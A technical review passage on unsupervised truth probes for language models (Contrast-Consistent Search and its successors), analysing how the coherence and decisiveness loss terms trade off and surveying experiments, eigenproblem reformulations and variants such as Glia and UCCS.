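Coherence does not require knowledge. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every claim and every negation is coherent, and so is a forecaster who is certain of one arbitrarily chosen world. Measures of indecisiveness penalise the constant 0.5, but they give certainty the best possible score whether or not it is justified. The indecisiveness term in the CCS loss also conflicts with coherence.

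### Coherent credences that carry no information

A richer list of claims can make it incoherent to assign 0.5 to everything. If "warm and rainy", "warm and dry" and "cold and rainy" each get 0.5, they sum to 1.5, although at most one of them can be true. But some uninformative assignment is always coherent. Equal weights on the four worlds give each of these claims 0.25, and a probe could ignore the activations and output the same numbers for every day of the year.

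Adding more claims to the list does not rule out dogmatism. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and Dragonevskiy mentions a coherent flat-earther. No bettor can construct a Dutch book against either of them. Each world is a corner of the coherent set, so credences of 0 and 1 that match some world are coherent however long the list is, though only the assignment that matches the actual world is correct.

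A probe has less freedom than a dogmatic forecaster, because it must compute all its credences from activations with a single set of weights. Burns and colleagues also remove the simplest dogmatic solution, in which the probe accepts every text ending in "Yes" and rejects every text ending in "No". Before training, they subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The input to the sigmoid then averages exactly b, the probe's constant, over each group. The probe can't accept every "Yes" text and reject every "No" text, because the first would require b to be positive and the second would require it to be negative. It can still become certain based on some other feature unrelated to truth.

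### Measures of indecisiveness

The CCS loss measures the indecisiveness of a pair by min(q, q′)². Burns and colleagues also read this term as a version of the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. For a coherent pair, the term falls from 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5) to 0 at certainty. Among incoherent pairs, rejecting both texts, (0, 0), scores 0 and accepting both, (1, 1), scores 1, although the credences are equally extreme.

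Hess and Levine point out that it is unclear what should replace this term when the list has more than two credences. They propose several measures that start from the projection p*, the nearest coherent list. One of them uses entropy. The entropy of a distribution π over worlds is

H(π) = −(the sum over all worlds w of π(w) ln π(w))

This is the surprise that someone with these probabilities should expect on learning which world is actual. It is 0 for someone who is certain of one world and largest for equal weights. Many distributions can yield the same credences, however. Credences of 0.5 in "warm" and 0.5 in "rainy" could come from equal weights on all four worlds, with an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39. They could also come from equal weights on "warm and rainy" and "cold and dry" alone, with an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. Hess and Levine take the maximum, so that a list gets no credit for information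 it doesn't contain:

J(q) = the maximum of H(π) over all distributions π that yield p*

Entropy is the expected penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule, and Hess and Levine suggest that one could use another proper rule instead. If the penalty is (1 − π(w))² for the world w that occurs, as in the Brier score, then a claim with projected credence p and its negation get

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

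Another proposal is to measure indecisiveness by how far p* lies from u, the least decisive coherent list. The measure is −L(u, p*) or −L(p*, u), with a minus sign because lists farther from u are more decisive. Under the logarithmic rule, u comes from giving all worlds equal weight. For a claim and its negation, u is (0.5, 0.5), and for "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.25). Credences of 0.5 in all three weather claims are also coherent, but they are more decisive because they imply that warmth and rain always occur together.

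Dragonevskiy uses a simpler measure of decisiveness, which applies to one credence at a time and needs no projection:

1 − H(p)/H(0.5)

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution that assigns probability p to a claim and 1 − p to its negation. The measure is 0 for a credence of 0.5 and 1 for certainty.

The table gives the values for coherent pairs (p, 1 − p). The first three measures fall as the credences become more decisive, and the others rise.

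| Measure | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS term, min(q, q′)² | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.199 |
| Expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| Distance from u, squared error | 0 | 0.08 | 0.405 |
| Distance from u, binary KL, L(p*, u) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.989 |
| Distance from u, binary KL, L(u, p*) | 0 | 0.174 | 1.661 |
| Normalised entropy, 1 − H(p)/H(0.5) | 0 | 0.119 | 0.714 |

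All the measures rank the three pairs in the same order, but they would train a probe differently. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the CCS term drops by 64% and entropy by only 12%. The CCS term therefore pushes a probe strongly away from the middle, while most of the possible reduction in entropy comes from moving credences beyond 0.7. The order of the arguments in the KL distance also matters. L(p*, u) cannot exceed 1.39 for a pair, but L(u, p*) grows without limit as p approaches 1. A loss that contains −L(u, p*) therefore has no minimum, and training could lower it forever by moving closer to certainty.

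Entropy and u also depend on which claims are in the list. Suppose the list contains only "warm", and a researcher adds "hot", which implies "warm". There are now three worlds (hot, warm but not hot, and cold), and equal weights on them give "warm" a credence of 2/3. Adding "hot" has therefore raised the least decisive credence in "warm" from 1/2 to 2/3 without any new evidence about the weather.

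### How the CCS loss rewards incoherence

Suppose a probe assigns a claim a credence of 0.7, and that this is the right credence because 70% of similar claims are true. If the probe assigns the claim's negation 0.3, the pair is coherent, and the CCS loss is 0 for incoherence plus 0.09 for indecisiveness. If it assigns the negation 0.15 instead, the two credences sum to 0.85, which makes the incoherence term 0.0225, but the indecisiveness term drops to 0.0225. The total is 0.045, half the loss of the coherent pair.

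In general, if the credence in the claim is fixed at q, which is at least 0.5, and its partner is x, the loss is

(q + x − 1)² + x²

The loss is smallest at x = (1 − q)/2, which is half the coherent partner, and its value there is half the loss of the coherent pair.

| Credence in the claim | Coherent partner and its loss | Cheapest partner and its loss | Guaranteed betting profit against the cheapest pair | Final credence |
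|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, loss 0.25 | 0.25, loss 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.3, loss 0.09 | 0.15, loss 0.045 | 0.075 | 0.775 |
| 0.95 | 0.05, loss 0.0025 | 0.025, loss 0.00125 | 0.0125 | 0.9625 |

Burns and colleagues derive the probe's answer from the final credence, which is the average of q and 1 − q′. Taking this average turns the incoherence into overconfidence, so a fair coin gets a 62.5% chance of heads.

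This happens because lowering the partner of a coherent pair by a small amount ε adds only ε² to the incoherence term but reduces the indecisiveness term by about 2(1 − q)ε. A little incoherence therefore always reduces the loss unless the probe is already certain. Giving coherence more weight shrinks this effect but doesn't remove it. If the incoherence term counts nine times as much, the best partner for 0.7 is 0.27, which gives a loss of 0.081, compared with 0.09 for the coherent partner, 0.3.

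For credences between about 0.41 and 0.5, the loss can favour the opposite answer to the one the credence leans towards. For example, a credence of 0.45 in a claim leans slightly towards "no". Pairing it with the coherent credence in the claim's negation, 0.55, gives a loss of 0.203, while pairing it with 0.275 gives 0.151. The lower-loss pair produces a final credence of 0.59, which leans towards "yes".

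These calculations hold one credence fixed. If training can move both freely, it ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the loss is zero. The pair is then coherent, but the probe is certain about a claim that should get a credence of 0.7. A linear probe can approach this state without any new information. Multiplying its weights and constant by 3 turns (0.7, 0.3) into (0.93, 0.07) and cuts the loss from 0.09 to 0.005 without changing any yes-or-no answer. A trained probe's decisiveness may therefore reflect little more than the length of its weight vector.

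*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., 2023) gives an example of how misleading CCS outputs can be. Fry and colleagues trained CCS probes on two parts of UnifiedQA: the encoder, which reads the question, and the decoder, which produces the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the encoder probe's outputs suggested much higher confidence than the decoder probe's, but its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. A probe can be accurate even if its outputs cluster around 0.5, because its answer depends only on which of the two outputs is larger. Fry and colleagues suggest that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities. Their example covers one model and one dataset, but nothing in the loss prevents the same mismatch elsewhere.

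The conflict hardly matters for facts that the model knows. If its credence that cats are mammals is 0.99, the coherent credence in the negation is 0.01 and the one that minimizes the loss is 0.005, but the losses differ by only 0.00005. Burns and colleagues designed the method for clear-cut questions and leave calibration and less clear-cut questions to future work. The conflict matters more for forecasts and disputed questions, where a credence near the middle may be the right one. It can also matter for a settled fact that the model does not know, such as which of two obscure rivers is longer.

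A few such claims can dominate training. Suppose 10% of the contrast pairs concern coin flips, with credences of 0.5, and in the rest the model gives the true statement a credence of 0.99. If all pairs are coherent, the coin flips account for 99.6% of the total loss. Training can then reduce the loss most by finding any feature that separates the two texts about a coin flip.

The measures that Hess and Levine base on the projection avoid part of this problem. Replacing an incoherent list with its projection p* always lowers the total loss, because it removes the incoherence and leaves J, which depends only on p*, unchanged. Under the CCS loss, the same replacement can increase the loss. For example, (0.7, 0.15) projects to (0.775, 0.225), which raises the loss from 0.045 to 0.051. But Hess and Levine's measures still create pressure towards certainty. If the credence in the claim is fixed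 at 0.7, lowering the credence in its negation somewhat below 0.3 still reduces the total loss, because it moves the projection away from the middle.

### Whether coherence favours decisiveness by itself

Hess and Levine also consider dropping the indecisiveness term altogether. They suggest that noise might make a coherent probe decisive anyway. Let the raw output of a probe be the number that goes into the sigmoid. Suppose that for a claim it varies randomly, with standard deviation S, around the value that corresponds to a credence of p, and that for the negation it varies independently around the value for 1 − p. The slope of the sigmoid at p is p(1 − p), which is steepest at p = 0.5. Noise in the raw output therefore becomes an error of about p(1 − p)S in each credence, and the variance of q + q′ − 1 is about 2S²p²(1 − p)². Under either version of KL divergence, the incoherence of the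 pair is about (q + q′ − 1)² / (4p(1 − p)), so

expected incoherence ≈ S²p(1 − p)/2

This is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With squared error, the expected incoherence is 2S²p²(1 − p)², which falls even faster near 0 and 1, so the argument doesn't depend on using KL.

If it worked, the argument would remove the need for a term that conflicts with coherence. But it treats S as fixed, and S depends on the probe. When the noise comes from the activations, for instance from irrelevant details of wording, a linear probe multiplies it by its weights. If each activation has independent noise with standard deviation s, then S² = s²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The expected incoherence becomes

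s²‖w‖²p(1 − p)/2

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) finds a penalty of the same form for classifiers trained on deliberately noisy inputs, and notes that it encourages both confident predictions and small weights. A probe trained only to be coherent can minimize this penalty through small weights alone. If all the weights and the constant are zero, the probe outputs 0.5 for every text, noise has no effect on it, and its incoherence is exactly zero. The indecisiveness term was meant to exclude this degenerate solution.

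One can also calculate which way training would push a probe that starts somewhere in between. If the weights change in length but not direction, the raw output and its noise scale in proportion. The table compares fixed noise with noise that is always a tenth of the raw output.

| Credence p | Expected incoherence, S fixed at 0.2 | Expected incoherence, S a tenth of the raw output |
|---|---|---|
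| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.0042 | 0.0008 |
| 0.95 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

The argument holds only if the noise doesn't depend on the probe's weights. If the noise grows with the weights, incoherence rises with the credence until the credence is a little above 0.9, and then falls. Training can therefore make a probe with moderate credences less incoherent by shrinking its weights, which moves its credences back to 0.5. Only a probe that is already very confident would move towards certainty. Fry and colleagues fix the length of the weights in an alternative loss, which rules out the solution with zero weights. Even then, training could find a direction along which the activations barely vary, so that the probe outputs roughly 0.5 for everything. When Dragonevskiy trained whole models for coherence, some runs collapsed, either to 0.5 or to unfounded certainty.

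### Scoring credences against the truth

The conflict disappears when labels, the correct answers, are available and a proper scoring rule compares the credences with them. If a claim of a certain kind is true with probability r, the expected Brier penalty for a credence of q is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

The probe can't change r(1 − r), and the other term is zero only at q = r. By the same reasoning, the best credence in the negation is 1 − r. The best pair is therefore coherent without a separate coherence term, and exactly as decisive as the facts warrant. Nobody needs to know r in advance, because each label is a 0 or a 1 and averaging over many claims gives the frequency.

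For claims that are true 70% of the time, the two losses rank four pairs in opposite orders:

| Credences (q, q′) | CCS loss | Expected Brier penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0.420 |
| (0.7, 0.15) | 0.045 | 0.443 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.0025 | 0.545 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.600 |

A labelled score still rewards decisiveness when the probe has information to justify it. Suppose the activations separate these claims into two equal groups, with 95% of claims true in the first and 45% in the second. A probe that outputs 0.95 for the first group and 0.45 for the second, instead of 0.7 for every claim, lowers the expected penalty per claim from 0.21 to about 0.15.

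Incoherence can't improve a labelled score either. Predd and colleagues proved that, for continuous proper rules, any incoherent list of probabilities scores worse than some coherent list in every world. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that this condition is optimal. Dragonevskiy concludes that one can add a penalty for incoherence to a proper score without the two conflicting at the optimum. However, with thousands of activations and only a few hundred labels, a probe can fit its training examples perfectly and still be overconfident about claims it hasn't seen.

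If one replaces the true frequency r in the formula with the probe's own credence q, the expected penalty becomes q(1 − q), the Brier version of Hess and Levine's measure. Indecisiveness is thus the penalty a forecaster would expect if their credences were exactly right, and any forecaster can reduce it to zero by becoming certain. Labels make the penalty depend on the actual frequencies, so unfounded certainty incurs a large penalty. Without labels, the loss is the same for a credence of 0.5 in a coin flip and a credence of 0.5 in a fact the model knows.

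Andrews therefore proposes using penalties for incoherence to evaluate models and to supplement other training signals, but not as an objective on their own. Labels for only some of the claims may be enough. Dragonevskiy adds a Brier penalty for claims whose truth is known and leaves out claims about fictional entities, for which 0.5 is the honest answer. Such labels don't directly help with the questions that motivated Burns and colleagues, where human judges can't tell which answer is correct. A probe trained on easier questions would have to generalize to them.

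## Experiments with probes trained without labels

CCS was moderately successful on the models available in 2022. Later experiments suggest that most of its accuracy comes from the term that penalises indecisiveness, and that this term does more than prevent the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

### The CCS procedure

Burns and colleagues take questions with two possible answers and put each question into a template twice, once with each answer. For example, a film review becomes one text that ends by calling the review positive and another that ends by calling it negative. Because a model's answers can depend on the wording of the prompt, they wrote 8 to 13 templates for each dataset.

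The researchers then run the model on each text and save the activations of the last token, usually at the last layer. By that token, the model has processed both the question and the proposed answer.

The two texts in a pair differ in their final word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. The probe should pick up only the difference in truth, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and those of the "No" texts from each "No" text. Suppose one activation averages 5 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts, and for a particular question it is 5.4 and 0.7. After the subtraction, the values are 0.4 and −0.3. This removes the gap of 4 that came from the answer word and leaves only what is specific to this question. Subtracting the overall average of 3 from both would have given 2.4 and −2.3, and the answer word would still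 account for most of the difference. The researchers also rescale the activations, but this matters less.

Burns and colleagues then train the probe by gradient descent on the CCS loss. The weights start in a random direction, and different starts can produce different probes, so they train ten and keep the one with the lowest loss. This selection doesn't require labels. The final credence in "yes" is the average of q and 1 − q′.

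Training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their experiments, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This choice uses one bit of information from the labels and prevents accuracy on a test set from falling below 50%.

They also describe a way to identify which end of the probe means "true" without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" at opposite ends. If the ends stand for true and false, exactly one of the claims is true, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false, and the probe will put it at the false end. Conjunctions can distinguish the two ends because swapping true and false leaves the rule for "not" unchanged but turns "and" into "or". The method only works if the model represents the truth of conjunctions. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky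 (2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised and investigated why it performed poorly on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest.

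The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question directly and picks the answer with the higher output probability. Models often assign a higher probability to one answer word regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold until the predictions were split evenly between the two answers. They also trained a probe with labels to estimate the highest achievable accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

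| Model | Zero-shot, balanced | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS gained 4 points on average, but only a little under 2 points without T5. CCS was also less sensitive to wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting. The labelled probe scored more than 12 points higher than CCS, which shows that the activations held a good deal of information that CCS didn't find.

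Misleading prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs by 9.5 points but did not lower the accuracy of the probe on the model's encoder. The misleading answers were absurd, such as that a telescope works by eye beams, but a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The outputs may therefore have become less accurate because the prompt was unusual, and not because the model was imitating falsehoods. When the probe was applied to the decoder instead, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the outputs.

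Another experiment gives better evidence that CCS can find information that the outputs lack. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and placed the proposed answer in the middle of the text instead of at the end. With this placement, the output at the last token should contain little information about whether the answer is right. On Amazon reviews, CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for predictions from the outputs.

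The probes also worked on tasks they were not trained on. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. However, the researchers normalised each new dataset with its own averages, so the transfer still required unlabelled examples of the new task.

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use probabilities. They subtracted the activations of one text in each pair from those of the other and found the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the top principal component. Classifying questions by their position along this direction was 70.1% accurate, only about a percentage point less than CCS. Because this method requires neither coherence nor decisiveness, it is unclear how much either contributes to the accuracy of CCS.

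### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, addressed this by training probes on each term of the loss separately. They used nine datasets and 30 random starts, and read the activations at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, an autoregressive model, at both the answer word and the full stop after it. Their indecisiveness term was a symmetric version, min(q, q′, 1 − q, 1 − q′)², which is zero whenever either credence is 0 or 1. This term therefore does not penalise a probe for accepting both texts with certainty, whereas the original term does.

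At the answer word, full CCS reached 87% to 100% accuracy on five datasets, and nearly every start gave the same accuracy. It was less reliable on the other four, which test inference and everyday reasoning. Its accuracy there (mean ± standard deviation, in percent) was 79 ± 10 on EntailmentBank, 71 ± 14 on SNLI, 59 ± 6 on COPA and 54 ± 6 on RTE. Schouten and Bloem compared the terms on the five reliable datasets. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

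| Dataset | Full CCS | Indecisiveness term only | Incoherence term only | Incoherence term only, 0.5 ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Probes trained only to be decisive did almost as well as full CCS, while those trained only to be coherent did far worse. The usual explanation is that the coherence-only probes settle on the degenerate solution of assigning 0.5 to every text. The last column shows a test of this explanation.

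A probe without a constant reaches the degenerate solution if its weights are all zero, or if they point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. There are many such directions when there are fewer texts than activations per text. For example, 1,000 texts with 4,096 activations each leave at least 3,096 independent ones. Schouten and Bloem ruled out zero weights by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1. They removed the directions without variation using a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary.

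With both changes, coherence-only probes did no better overall. The same changes shifted the accuracy of full CCS by at most a point. The indecisiveness term must therefore do more than exclude the degenerate solution.

Schouten and Bloem's explanation concerns directions along which the activations vary only slightly. Suppose that along one such direction a probe's outputs before the sigmoid are 0.02 for the "Yes" text and 0.01 for the "No" text. The credences are then 0.505 and 0.5025, and the incoherence term is 0.00006. Another direction gives outputs of 3 and −2.5, which separate the texts clearly, but the credences are 0.953 and 0.076, and the incoherence term is 0.0008, about 14 times as large. Training on the incoherence term alone favours the first direction, even though that direction hardly distinguishes the texts. Removing directions with exactly zero variance doesn't help, because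 those with very little variance remain.

The indecisiveness term counteracts this. With the length of the weights fixed, a probe can produce extreme credences only if it points in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The weight vectors on IMDB fit this account. Probes trained only for coherence pointed almost entirely away from the directions of highest variance. Probes trained only for decisiveness had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the single direction of highest variance, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes trained with full CCS fell in between.

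High variance helps here because the two texts in a contrast pair are nearly identical except for the answer, so whatever the answer changes is likely to be a major source of variation, especially at the answer word. The decisiveness-only probes therefore succeeded partly because of how researchers built the datasets, since high variance has no inherent connection to truth. Adding coherence still raised accuracy by 6 points on IMDB and by 3 on the translations, and it reduced the variation between starts.

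### Coherence relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem conclude that the probe's raw outputs for a pair should be close to opposite in comparison with their size. Call the two raw outputs a and b. They propose two objectives, both with weights of fixed length and both added up over all pairs:

Ratio: minimise the sum of (a + b)² divided by the sum of (a² + b²)

Difference: minimise the sum of (a + b)² − (a² + b²), which equals the sum of 2ab

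The ratio is 0 when the outputs are always exact opposites and 2 when they are always equal. It is 1.8 for the outputs 0.02 and 0.01, and 0.016 for 3 and −2.5, so it now ranks the two pairs correctly. The difference also ranks them correctly, at 0.0004 and −15, but it still somewhat favors directions with large outputs, because doubling both outputs quadruples the difference and leaves the ratio unchanged.

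Both objectives are eigenproblems, so linear algebra gives the best direction exactly. The sum of 2ab is a quadratic function of the weights, and its minimum over weight vectors of length 1 is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the activations. The corresponding eigenvector is the weight vector that reaches this minimum. This requires no gradient descent, so the result does not depend on a random start.

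The table compares the results with 30 runs of CCS and with the top principal component of the differences, again in percent.

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Difference | Ratio | Top principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, answer | 86, 87, 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 99 | 99 | 51 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48, 93, 94 | 89 | 90 | 86 |
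| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 82 | 73 | 77 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 53 | 52 | 54 |
| RTE, answer | 46, 50, 61 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

The eigenproblems match CCS's accuracy where CCS is reliable, and elsewhere they fall between its worst and best runs. Each eigenproblem always gives the same answer, whereas CCS's accuracy depends on its random start. On EntailmentBank, CCS scored 48% from one start and 94% from another. The eigenproblems aren't more accurate than a typical CCS run, and on SNLI the ratio version was 13 points below the CCS median. Keeping the lowest-loss run of ten, as Burns and colleagues did, might also remove much of the spread, but only if runs with lower loss are more accurate.

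The top principal component failed on cities at the full stop because truth was the second-largest source of variation there. The second component classified 97% of the statements correctly. Finding the top component means maximising (a − b)², which equals a² + b² − 2ab, so directions with large activations can score highly even if a and b aren't opposites. The difference objective drops a² + b² and keeps only the product.

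*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) introduced Contrast Consistent Reflection, a method for finding a plane across which the activations for the two texts are mirror images. Schouten and Bloem show that a version of this method with squared distances has the same solution as their difference objective.

The other proposal comes from Fry and colleagues. Their Midpoint-Displacement loss, averaged over pairs and with weights of length 1, is

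λ(a + b)² − (1 − λ)(a − b)²

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. At λ = 1 only coherence counts. At λ = 0 only separation counts, and the result is the top principal component. At λ = ½ the expression simplifies to 2ab, so it is Schouten and Bloem's difference objective.

Fry and colleagues searched for the λ that best reproduced the directions found by CCS, and it was at least 0.9 for every model and dataset. The λ that gave the highest accuracy was often close to 0. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, accuracy was 75.6% when λ was tuned for accuracy and 71.1% for CCS. They needed labels to choose λ, so this isn't a fair comparison of unsupervised methods. Still, the results suggest that CCS often puts more weight on coherence than is best for accuracy, which agrees with Schouten and Bloem's results on a different model.

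Fry and colleagues also tested random directions as a baseline, and these averaged 63.9% accuracy. On GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model, random directions were slightly more accurate than CCS, at 56.0% against 55.1%. On IMDB with UnifiedQA's encoder, they reached 79%. Evidently, building and normalising contrast pairs makes much of the information about the answer available before any training. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, and that the exact form of the loss is not essential.

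### Detecting more than one feature

An eigenproblem gives a complete set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two texts of a pair are opposed along it. If the pairs differ in only one respect, one eigenvalue should stand out. This happened for Amazon reviews, but for SNLI the eigenvalues were spread over several directions. In general, they were more spread out on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

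On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out. Each question in this dataset describes an event and asks which of two choices is its more likely cause or effect. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the choice in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the choice in which they were gracious scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

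Coherence can't distinguish these two directions because in many COPA questions one choice is pleasant and the other unpleasant, so sentiment flips within a pair just as truth does. The eigenvalues can show that there is more than one candidate direction, but Schouten and Bloem needed labels to confirm which one tracked the correct choice. More generally, many features unrelated to truth can minimise the CCS loss.

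Coherence rules out some candidates when the set of statements is richer. Schouten and Bloem took statements about cities in four versions, such as "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Japan", and the negation of each. They found three perpendicular directions, each separating the statements by one feature: whether the statement is true, whether its version without "not" is true, and whether it contains "not". The first two features always agree for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those could learn either. They differ for "Paris is not in Japan", which is true although "Paris is in Japan" is false. Adding "not" reverses the first feature and leaves the second unchanged, so only the first is coherent across a statement and its negation.

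The method is also limited for researchers who want to change a model's behaviour as well as read its activations. The direction that best separates true from false texts can differ from the direction in which activations move when a statement changes from true to false, because other features may be correlated with truth. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find these two directions separately, but each of their formulations gives the same direction for both.

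### CCS outputs as probabilities

High accuracy doesn't show that a probe's outputs are sensible probabilities. In an example from Fry and colleagues, the more confident of two probes was barely better than chance, while the less confident one was almost always right.

A CCS probe's answer depends only on which of its two outputs is larger, so the probe can also be right when its credences are badly incoherent. If the raw outputs are 2 and 1.5, the probe gives the claim 0.88 and its negation 0.82, yet the final credence is 0.53 and the answer is "yes". Fry and colleagues found that this happens in practice. When they plotted the activations of T5 on BoolQ, the line at which the probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate the true texts from the false ones. CCS is usually described as finding two clusters and drawing a boundary between them, but that description was wrong in this case.

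Schouten and Bloem's experiments support the same conclusion. The length of a probe's weight vector determines how extreme its outputs are, and fixing it at 1 (along with removing the empty directions) hardly affected accuracy. The probe's answers therefore don't show what the length should be, and without labels there is nothing else to check it against. A CCS output of 0.9 may indicate more confidence than an output of 0.6, but it doesn't mean that 90% of claims with that output are true.

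### Changes to the objective

*Does It Know?* (2023) extends CCS to Uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), in which the probe learns from unlabelled data to classify a text as true, false or uncertain. The researchers discard the cases classified as uncertain and report that accuracy on the rest improves across a range of models and tasks. For example, suppose a probe would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but only 15 of the 30 it classifies as uncertain. Discarding those 30 raises its accuracy from 70% to 79% (55 of 70). Such a gain shows that the probe can tell harder cases from easier ones, but not that it is calibrated, which would require its probabilities to match how often the texts are true.

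To test the uncertain class directly, the same researchers built TYMES, a dataset of true and falsified facts from news articles, each with a date. For any model, one can select the events that happened after its training data ended and use them to check whether indecision is appropriate. Such checks are rare, but this one is imperfect because some later events were predictable, and a model could reasonably be confident about those.

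Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, removed the need for an incoherence term. Their method, Glia, passes the probe's outputs for the two texts through a softmax function:

P(yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

P(no) is defined in the same way, so the two always sum to 1. The probe is therefore coherent on each pair by construction, and training can't make it more decisive by making it less coherent. The loss has a term that rewards entropy, which pushes credences towards 0.5, and an indecisiveness term, min(P, 1 − P)^0.3, which pushes them towards 0 or 1.

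The method mainly rewards decisiveness, although Scoville and colleagues present it as entropy maximisation. They give the indecisiveness term ten times the weight of the entropy term. Moving from 0.5 to certainty lowers the indecisiveness penalty by 8.1, while the entropy of a pair can't exceed 0.69. The method also isn't designed to produce calibrated probabilities. The raw outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax can only produce values between 0.12 and 0.88, which the researchers stretch to the range from 0 to 1.

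Glia differs from CCS in several other ways. The probe is a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. The researchers replace bare answers such as "Yes" with descriptions such as "Cap on liability". They train nine probes and keep the most decisive one. They also determine which end of the probe's output range means "true" by first training the probe briefly on the activations of the answer labels.

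The combined gains over CCS were large. On average over sentiment, contract and legal-issue questions, Glia with Mistral-7B had an F1 score of 92.2, compared with 69.7 for CCS. (F1 is a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 100.) To find the source of the gains, Scoville and colleagues removed one component at a time on the contract questions:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
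| CCS | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Glia with the CCS loss | 92.1 | 69.6 |
| Glia with the original answer labels | 86.5 | 75.7 |
| Glia with one probe instead of nine | 93.1 | 70.4 |
| Full Glia | 93.4 | 80.1 |

For Mistral, the new loss added only about 1 point, while the descriptive answers added 7. For Llama, the new loss added more than 10 points. The gains from the new loss reflect the difference between two ways of rewarding decisiveness, one of which includes an entropy term. They don't measure the value of coherence, because the softmax makes the incoherence term zero under either loss.

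The method also relies on some labels, since the prompts for the contract and legal-issue questions contained six solved examples. Finding the "true" end without test labels worked well for Mistral but often failed for Llama, whose score on legal issues fell from 78.3 to 51.2. In most tests, the researchers trained and evaluated the probes on the same questions, though they did not use the labels in training.

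A third variant keeps the CCS loss and changes the evaluation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair a harmful statement with a safe one and follow each with "Yes" and with "No". Let s and s′ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h and h′ those for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s should be close to h′, and s′ close to h. The first measure, Polar Consistency, is

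½[(s − h′)² + (s′ − h)²]

with a minus sign if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour opposite statements. The second is the Contradiction Index, sh + s′h′, which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

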